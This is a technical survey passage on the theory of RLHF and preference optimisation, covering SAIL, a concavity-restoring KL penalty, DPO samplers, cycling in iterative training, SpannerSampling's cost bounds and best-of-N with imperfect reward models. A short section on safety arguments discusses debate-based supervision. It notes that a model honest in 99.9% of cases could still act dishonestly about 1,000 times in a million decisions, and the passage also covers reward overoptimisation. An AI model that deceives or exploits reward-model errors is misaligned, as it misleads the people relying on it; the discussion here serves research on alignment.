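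The upper level fits the reward r. The lower level finds π_r, the policy that maximises r minus the KL penalty.

A gradient step on r has to account for how π_r shifts when r changes. For a neural network, computing that shift exactly means solving a system of equations built from the second derivatives of the policy's objective, with one derivative for every pair of weights. A policy with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ of these derivatives. Approximations exist, but Ding and colleagues warn that they can be arbitrarily bad.

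Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, avoid second derivatives by training two policies for each reward update. One maximises the lower-level objective, and the other maximises the same objective plus a small multiple of the upper-level one. The method uses the difference between the gradients at these two policies, divided by the small multiple, in place of the missing derivative. It needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples to get within ε of the optimum, or 10 million for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof covers neural networks, but it assumes that the gradient of the reward loss is never small far from the optimum, which excludes much of what makes neural networks hard to analyse.

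### From two levels to one

SAIL removes the lower level with DPO's substitution, which writes the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. This leaves a single objective to maximise, J(π), which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed and the responses sampled from π itself. The gradient therefore has a DPO part, which adjusts the implicit rewards of the sampled responses, and a sampling part, which adjusts which responses the policy samples. Online DPO uses only the DPO part. Gaur and colleagues object that SAIL inherits DPO's assumption that the policy can be any distribution.

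Ding and colleagues also let the policy label some of its own pairs, using its implicit reward to choose the winner. They tested three versions on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 compared their responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The last column comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Extra time over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
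| None | 34.0% | 8.10 | |
| DPO | 39.1% | 8.05 | |
| SAIL, dataset responses, own labels | 36.4% | 8.08 | 12% |
| SAIL, new responses, own labels | 50.4% | 8.33 | 86% |
| SAIL, new responses, reward model's labels | 47.2% | 8.61 | 189% |

Sampling new responses clearly helped. But the baseline is offline DPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the sampling part of the gradient and how much any online method would have achieved.

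The sampling part also moves the optimum. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. The best KL-regularised policy gives A 99.995% of the time. Nearly every pair sampled from that policy compares A with itself, so the label is random and J is −0.693, the same as before training. J is highest when the policy gives A only 81% of the time, because about 30% of the pairs then compare A with B, and their labels are partly predictable.

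Perfectly optimising SAIL's exact objective would therefore leave the policy well short of the best one. Online DPO doesn't have this problem here, because its update is zero at the best policy. The distortion is probably smaller in Ding and colleagues' experiments, where the added gradient has a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 and at most 40% of the data comes from the new distribution.

### Why the objective's shape blocks a guarantee

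Ding and colleagues list among their contributions a procedure that "converges to ground truth with provable guarantees". However, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that SAIL lacked a formal convergence guarantee, and set out to supply one.

The easiest objectives to maximise are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. They then satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

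‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ( J(θ*) − J(θ) ),

where θ are the policy's weights and θ* the best ones. The gradient can be small only if the objective is already close to its maximum, so gradient ascent can't get stuck elsewhere.

SAIL's objective is not concave. In the two-response example, J falls from its peak toward −0.693 as the policy approaches either "always A" or "always B", and its gradient approaches zero. A concave function cannot flatten out on both sides of a peak.

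Wu, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the sampling part. Its contribution to the curvature includes a positive and a negative piece, both weighted by the log-sigmoid in J. If that weight were the same for every pair, the two pieces would cancel exactly. As the policy moves away from the reference, the weights vary more between pairs, and the negative piece can outweigh the positive one. Another term, which combines the sampling and DPO parts, can have either sign.

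They also state that J is strongly concave in a small region around the starting policy. Their proof has a sign error in the negative piece, and the two-response example contradicts the result. When the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time and β = 0.1, J curves upwards at the starting policy. The case for changing the objective is therefore stronger than their paper suggests.

### A penalty that restores concavity

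Wu, Liu and colleagues add a second KL penalty, with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual one:

J_γ(π) = J(π) − γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The paper assumes a log-linear policy, in which the logit of each response is a weighted sum of fixed features. The curvature of the new penalty is then the covariance of those features under the policy. If the features vary in every direction, subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature everywhere. The upward curvature of J is limited within a bounded region, so a large enough γ outweighs it. This conclusion holds despite the sign error, but the paper's formula for γ does not.

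Apart from a constant, the penalty is the supervised loss on the reference policy's responses. RPO adds the same kind of term for pessimism, and XPO subtracts it to encourage exploration. Adding the penalty therefore makes optimisation easier by discouraging the policy from moving away from the responses it already gives.

The two-response example, with an even reference policy and β = 0.1, shows the price.

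| γ | Where J_γ is concave | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not guaranteed away from the peak | 81% |
| 0.06 | Policies giving A 12% to 88% of the time | 64% |
| 0.23 | All policies | 55% |

With γ = 0.23, gradient ascent has only one place to go, but that policy is barely better than the reference.

The convergence proof uses projected gradient ascent, which moves the weights back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step takes them outside it. Let η be the step size and L the largest curvature. Apart from noise, each step multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by at most

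1 − 2ημ + η²L².

With the best step size, this factor is 1 − (μ/L)². If L is 10 times μ, reducing the squared distance by a factor of 100 takes about 460 steps. If L is 1,000 times μ, it takes about 4.6 million. The noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so reaching accuracy ε takes batches of order 1/ε and log(1/ε) steps, for a total of order (1/ε) · log(1/ε) samples. The paper's main theorem states this result for the objective value, but its bound shrinks only if L/μ is below 1.62. The appendix gives a bound on the weights that avoids this restriction.

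This rate is much better than Gaur and colleagues' ε^(−7/2), but it depends on stronger assumptions. The policy must be log-linear, which corresponds to training only a language model's last layer. The features must also keep varying in every direction throughout the allowed region, which becomes harder as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer responses. Since each feature vector has length at most 1, the guaranteed variance with 4,096 features can't exceed 1/4,096, so μ may be tiny. Wu, Liu and colleagues can derive L from their other assumptions, but they find that value too large to give a meaningful rate, so they assume a smaller one.

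SAIL also assumes that the sampled gradient is correct on average. Its pseudocode differentiates the loss on responses already sampled, which omits the part of the gradient that comes from sampling, so the assumption holds only if the implementation adds that part back.

For general differentiable policies, including neural networks, the proven guarantee is weaker. SAIL without the new penalty reaches a point with almost no gradient, using on the order of 1/ε² samples. In the two-response example, "always B" is nearly such a point.

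SAIL's main language-model experiments train small adapters inside the network, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

| Model | Method | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | SAIL | 23% | 29% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | SAIL with new penalty | 34% | 29% | 37% |
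| Phi-3 (3.8B) | DPO | 11% | 15% | 74% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | SAIL | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | SAIL with new penalty | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The penalty clearly helped Llama. On Phi-3, it doubled the wins but increased the losses, and the average score fell slightly. On a safety dataset, it raised the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29% to 43%.

Training only the last layer matches the theory better. With γ = 0.1, Llama's win rate rose from 5% to 13% and its loss rate fell from 69% to 59%. Phi-3 again had more wins and more losses. These runs used γ between 0.001 and 0.1, whereas the proof, with its sign corrected, needs γ above 2. The experiments therefore suggest that the penalty is useful, but not that it works by making the objective concave.

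### Accurate rewards and flat objectives

The reward model can also make an objective too flat to optimise quickly. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B equally often, A is better, and the reward model scores them 0.501 and 0.500. The reward model ranks them correctly, but the policy gradient is a thousand times smaller than it would be with scores of 1 and 0.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). A millionfold drop in variance, as in this example, raises this lower bound by a factor of 100. The proof also shows that the gradient can't start small and then grow rapidly, because the higher derivatives vanish with it.

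They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using another reward model as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models, including one with a variance of 0.630 that ranked only 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of these imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, this advantage disappeared and overoptimisation could occur.

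Poor coverage can also make optimisation harder, because rare good responses add little to the reward variance. If one response in a million has a reward 1 higher than the rest, it adds only about 0.000001 to the variance, and the objective is nearly flat even if the developer knows the rewards perfectly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes simple differences of scale but doesn't help when every response in the group gets the same score.

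### Choosing pairs so that errors shrink faster

For DPO, the choice of pairs affects both how fast gradient descent converges and how informative the labels are. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study a policy with a separate logit for each response and assume exact gradients. They measure the error on a pair as the difference between its true and implicit reward gaps.

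If training samples pairs uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This bound shrinks by a constant factor each step, which is called linear convergence. With the paper's best practical sampler, the error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). Each step roughly squares this bound, which is called quadratic convergence. Getting the bound below one in a million takes 27 steps with uniform sampling and five with the other sampler.

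The difference comes from the sigmoid. A small error in a pair's reward gap d changes the gradient in proportion to the sigmoid's slope, which is

1/(2 + e^d + e^(−d)).

Uniform sampling therefore corrects pairs with large gaps too slowly. If training samples each pair in inverse proportion to the slope, it corrects all pairs at the same rate, and the right step size cancels all but the second-order terms of the error. The true gaps are unknown, so the practical sampler uses the policy's implicit rewards instead. It mixes uniform pairs with pairs that combine a high-reward response and a low-reward one, as measured by those implicit rewards.

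When the gradients are noisy, the proof gives only linear convergence, down to an error level set by the noise. The gains on language models are correspondingly modest. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the win rate over the reference model was 73.3% for ordinary DPO, 78.3% for DPO with pairs from the current policy, and 80.7% for an approximation of the new sampler. On a second dataset, the new sampler beat current-policy sampling by 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the results.

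### Training loops that cycle or collapse

Even if every round reaches its exact optimum, the sequence of rounds may not converge. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* using IPO, because its optimum has a simple formula. Each round multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(w/β), where w is the response's average win rate against the sampled responses, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

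In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. If each round samples from the latest policy but keeps a uniform reference policy, small deviations from the minimax winner shrink only if β is above 0.29. With β = 0.1 they grow, and the policy keeps shifting toward whichever response beats its most likely one. If the latest policy also becomes the new reference, deviations grow for every β.

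When preferences contain no cycles, the policy can collapse onto a single response. If A beats B 73% of the time and β = 0.1, replacing the reference each round multiplies the odds of A by about 10. After five rounds, an even split becomes odds of about 100,000 to one. With a fixed reference, the odds would stay at about 10 to one. Chen, He and colleagues prove that both oscillation and collapse can occur, identify settings that guarantee stability, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

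Safety constraints can cause cycling too. A developer may want to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a limit. A standard approach penalises harmfulness, raising the penalty weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when it doesn't. Primal-dual training updates the policy and the penalty weight together, and each can keep overshooting in response to the other.

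The simplest model of this is a game in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps the players are 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. With optimistic updates, each player anticipates the other's move by doubling the current gradient and subtracting the previous one. The distance then shrinks to about 0.6% of its starting value over the same number of steps. Work from 2026 extends this kind of last-iterate convergence to preference training with safety constraints. Last-iterate convergence matters because developers deploy the last policy from training, whereas many earlier guarantees concern the average of all the policies.

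### PPO and GRPO as developers run them

PPO and GRPO maximise an objective that isn't concave, even when every response has its own logit. Razin and colleagues say this has made it hard to prove that the objective can be optimised efficiently, and that existing guarantees for RLHF mostly concern specialised algorithms that differ from the standard procedure.

Their positive result covers policies that have a separate logit for each response and are trained with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. If the reward model scores one good response far enough above the others, the time to improve is at most inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. Their result on low variance applies to language models in general, but it also assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. It shows only that training can be slow.

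These theorems leave out the sampling, finite steps and clipping of real training, as well as PPO's critic and GRPO's rescaled rewards, so they do not prove that either algorithm reaches the optimum of its objective in practice. Natural policy gradient, a related method, overcomes the problem of flat regions in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is as impractical here as in the two-level problem.

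### Safety arguments that assume convergence

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI rest on proofs about the end point of training. In debate, for example, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, and a proof may show that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses such proofs in its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* page says the guarantees hold only if training converges sufficiently, and raises the question of whether learning theory can detect when a model is at a local minimum.

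A reward curve that has stopped rising is weak evidence of convergence. The curve can flatten far from the optimum if the reward model gives responses similar scores, or if there is a good response that the policy almost never samples. In a game where policies cycle, the average score can stay constant while the policy keeps changing. Developers can look for these failures by measuring the variance of the rewards, comparing successive policies and restarting training from different points, but none of these checks can rule out a better policy.

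Convergence may also not be enough when a single error could do serious harm. AISI points out that online training bounds only the average error. A system that behaves honestly in 99.9% of cases would still act dishonestly about 1,000 times in a million decisions.

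## How much computation weak coverage costs: SpannerSampling

If the reference policy gives a good response to a prompt once in a million samples, finding one by sampling takes a million attempts on average. At 500 tokens each, that is 500 million tokens for a single prompt, or 5 trillion for 10,000 prompts. The number of labels can be much smaller. If a program can sort the million responses into 20 kinds, a person only has to label one of each kind.

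A guarantee on the number of labels doesn't limit the amount of sampling. XPO's bonus, for example, keeps the number of labels low even when the reference policy almost never gives a good response. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that such an algorithm must make up for poor coverage with extra computation.

### Counting samples and labels separately

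Running time depends on the model and the hardware, so Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm samples and, separately, the labels it requests. The algorithm can use the model only by submitting a prompt x and receiving a response y drawn from the reference policy, along with a list of d features φ(x, y). In a version with broader access, it can also sample from any other policy in the class. Either way, it learns a response's features only by sampling that response. It can then request a label, which is a noisy numerical reward rather than a comparison. Using comparisons would multiply the number of labels by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R.

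The policies are linear softmax policies:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θᵀφ(x, y)/β).

If the true reward is θ*ᵀφ for some weights θ*, the best KL-regularised policy is π_θ*, which is in the class. C is the largest ratio of this policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, and it is at most e^(R/β).

### The cost of finding a hidden response

The lower bound comes from a problem with one prompt. One response, y*, has reward 1, and all the others have reward 0. The feature vector of y* is θ*, an unknown unit vector, while every other response has a feature vector of zero. Labelling the other responses therefore gives no information about θ*. The algorithm can either sample from the reference policy until y* appears or guess a θ close to θ* and sample from π_θ.

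Suppose the reference policy produces y* once in a million samples, β = 0.05 and there are 1,000 features. The right θ, θ*, would produce y* more than 99% of the time. But a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.03 with θ*, so using it as θ less than doubles the chance of y*. The probability that a random guess raises that chance even to one in a thousand is below 10⁻²⁷, so guessing θ is no better than drawing the million samples from the reference policy.

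The theorem covers any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses. For R = 1, there are problems on which such an algorithm must draw at least a constant times

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

samples. The first term is the cost of guessing, and the other two limit the cost of waiting. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000, so the theorem proves no more than that even if C is larger. It holds in the more generous version too, so it applies to online DPO, XPO and any future method that obtains its responses by sampling.

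The result does not apply to other ways of obtaining responses. For example, a person could write y*. Some older algorithms assume a solver that directly finds the response with the highest θᵀφ. In this problem, such a solver would return y* for about half of random guesses of θ, but language models don't come with such a solver. The problem also has no easier prompts from which to learn θ*, whereas a real training set may have many.

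### How SpannerSampling saves labels

SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, first builds a "spanner", a small set of labelled pairs that represents the feature directions a good policy is likely to need. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw a pair of responses from the reference policy and take the difference v between their features.
2. Compute √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs labelled so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.
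3. If the result exceeds a threshold ν, get labels for both responses, add the pair to Σ and go to the next prompt. Otherwise, discard the pair and draw another, up to a fixed limit.

Step 2 measures uncertainty the same way as the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator. Each labelled pair reduces the uncertainty in its direction, which limits how many pairs can exceed the threshold. Suppose every v has length 1 and lies along one of 50 perpendicular directions, and ν = 0.1. Each direction then needs about 100 labelled pairs, or 5,000 in total, whether the algorithm samples a hundred thousand pairs or a billion.

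The second phase improves the policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit θ to all the labels by least squares.
2. Draw one response from the reference policy, and another from the reference policy reweighted by exp(a/β). Here a is the second response's predicted reward advantage over the first, which the algorithm sets to zero if the uncertainty exceeds ν.
3. Get labels for both responses.

The reweighting uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Setting uncertain predictions to zero keeps the number of draws close to C. Without this rule, an overestimate for an unfamiliar response could produce a policy whose ratio to the reference is far larger than C. The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

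Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting within ε of the optimal policy takes

n = d²R²/(β · min{ε, β}) labels and C · (R²/β²) · n² samples.

The label count doesn't depend on C. The sample count is proportional to C, which the lower bound implies is unavoidable in the worst case. The factor of n² may be avoidable, but Foster and colleagues leave that question open.

| Method | Labels | Computation |
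|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can grow in proportion to C | One sample per label, easy updates |
| XPO | About d²/ε² | One sample per label, but no efficient update known |
| SpannerSampling | About d²R²/(βε) when ε ≤ β | Samples grow in proportion to C, easy updates |

SpannerSampling is efficient only in the theoretical sense that the computation it needs is polynomial in C and the other quantities. With d = 100, R = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the formulas give a million labels and 10¹⁸ samples. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because it still works by rejection sampling. With the paper's settings and a million rounds in the second phase, it would draw about 36 million samples from the reference policy for each response, just to estimate the normalising constant.

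### Exploring only by changing the policy

XPO takes a more convenient approach, putting the exploration into the training loss and labelling whatever the resulting policy produces. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if every response it labels is an ordinary sample from some policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, but SpannerSampling is not, because it discards most of its samples before labelling and draws others from a truncated distribution.

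If the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no proper algorithm can guarantee both a label count polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and a running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and e^(1/β). The hypothesis is a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices. SpannerSampling, which is not proper, achieves both guarantees.

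The construction encodes such a problem in the features. Each response represents a clause in a logical formula, and θ represents an assignment of true or false to the variables. Almost every policy gives the same uninformative response nearly all the time. The exceptions are policies whose θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, and finding one means solving the logic problem. Xie and colleagues had left open whether XPO's updates can be carried out efficiently. The construction shows that no algorithm can do this on every problem of this kind, even though XPO needs few labels.

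This result does not apply to algorithms that choose which of their samples to label. Asghari and colleagues' method is one of these, but it has no guarantee of its own.

Optimism was computationally difficult before anyone applied it to language models. In each round, OLIVE, an algorithm for general reinforcement learning, chooses the policy and value estimates with the highest predicted return among those that fit the data. It needs relatively few trials, but *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) proves that making this choice is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP. The result holds even when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table and the algorithm knows all the relevant averages exactly.

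The hardness is specific to OLIVE's optimisation step. When the states and actions fit in a small table, other optimistic algorithms solve the learning problem quickly by dynamic programming. Dann and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, VALOR, for problems with rich observations in which each action has a predictable effect on a hidden state. VALOR relies on solvers for standard problems such as classification, and the computation it needs grows with the number of hidden states. Text generation is predictable in this sense, but its states are partial responses, and the number of possible partial responses is enormous.

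Likewise, only some algorithms need to search for a worst-case reward model, since χPO has a single-policy guarantee without that search. Other methods only move the computation to a different stage. For example, Kim, Yun and colleagues calculate which responses to sample before training begins. They leave open whether extra structure in the features would avoid repeating that calculation for every prompt.

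### From linear policies to language models

The linear softmax assumption amounts to training only the last layer, but Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that post-training a whole network also leaves its features nearly fixed.

Their lower bounds also apply to any richer class that contains the same hard problems, since it is at least as hard in the worst case. Real tasks may be much easier. Repeated-sampling experiments suggest that pre-trained models cover good responses reasonably well on many standard tasks, which would keep C manageable. SpannerSampling is harder to extend than the lower bounds. A transformer's features change during training, so it is unclear what a small representative set of responses would be, and Foster and colleagues call extending their algorithms to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. The paper is purely theoretical.

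Working token by token could greatly reduce the computation. If the optimal policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference policy does, it can still make a 100-token response 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. A second algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of samples that depends on the per-token ratio of 2 instead. Zhan and colleagues showed that covering each token is not enough when the data is fixed, but MTSS can return to any partial response, try different continuations and get new labels.

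MTSS requires a stronger assumption, that the optimal policy's choice of each token is linear softmax in the features. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, because the right first token depends on everything that could follow it. The other factors in MTSS's bound are also much worse than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues regard MTSS as a proof of concept.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They explicitly reward a model for novel and diverse behaviour, during training and at inference time, and study how its pre-trained knowledge can guide the search. They consider it unclear whether current reinforcement learning discovers new behaviour or only sharpens what the base model already does.

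### When more samples make best-of-N worse

A developer can also spend computation on sampling after training, by using best-of-N with a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how large N should be when the reward model is imperfect. Let ε be its root-mean-square error over the base model's responses, and let C now be the average ratio between a target policy and the base model. No algorithm can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4 relative to every such target, however much it samples. Best-of-N's loss is at most a constant times

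R · C · log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that no sampled response is good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second is the risk that the reward model overrates a sampled response.

For example, suppose half of the base model's responses have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have a reward of 0. The reward model scores all of them correctly except for one bad response, which the base model gives once in 10,000 samples and which gets a score of 1. Then ε = 0.01, and C = 2 for a policy that always gives a good response.

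| N | Chance of returning the overrated response | Bound, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |

The best N here is around 10, while choosing N from the bound would give about 100. A developer who doesn't know the reward model's errors can't easily find the best N, which may also differ from prompt to prompt.

Even the best N is not always enough. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01, or ten times ε. But if the largest ratio π/π_ref is also small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does nearly as well as any algorithm could.

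### A pessimistic way to choose

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the χ² penalty from χPO without training a policy:

1. Draw N responses and score them with the reward model r̂.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} over the responses is 1.
3. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0}. Return the first one accepted.

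With enough samples, this approximates the policy that maximises the score minus β times the χ² divergence. In the example above with β = 0.007, λ is about 0.49. The overrated response is about 37 times as likely as a good one to be accepted when drawn, but it is 5,000 times rarer, so the algorithm returns it only 0.7% of the time. Increasing N further doesn't change that. Best-of-10 does slightly better here, but the developer would have to know to stop at 10.

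The loss bound has the same form as χPO's. Setting β = ε/√C makes it proportional to ε√C, which matches the limit for all algorithms. This requires on the order of R√C/ε samples per prompt, up to logarithms. Some of this sampling is unavoidable, because any algorithm that draws fewer than about 1/ε samples loses roughly 1/N on some problem.

The χ² penalty also makes rejection sampling practical. The number of draws grows with the largest ratio the penalty allows, which is about R/β here but can be e^(R/β) with a KL penalty.

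Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 on mathematics and chemistry questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the base model. The weak reward model is OpenAssistant's, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the strong one is ArmoRM, with 8 billion.

| Base model | Weak, best-of-N | Weak, pessimism | Strong, best-of-N | Strong, pessimism |
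|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The standard errors are between 0.8 and 2 points. With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every base model worse, and pessimism prevented this. With the strong reward model, best-of-N was slightly ahead on three models and clearly ahead on Mistral. Many of the differences on the other question sets were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in a small test on AlpacaEval 2.

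The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed N for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly. The theory predicts this when answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal policy then assigns probability to the correct answers in proportion to their probabilities under the base model. The average and largest ratios between the two models' probabilities are therefore equal.

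For one GSM8K question that the researchers examined in detail, ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one. Best-of-N will choose a correct answer to such a question once N is large enough, so the caution that pessimism adds is unnecessary.
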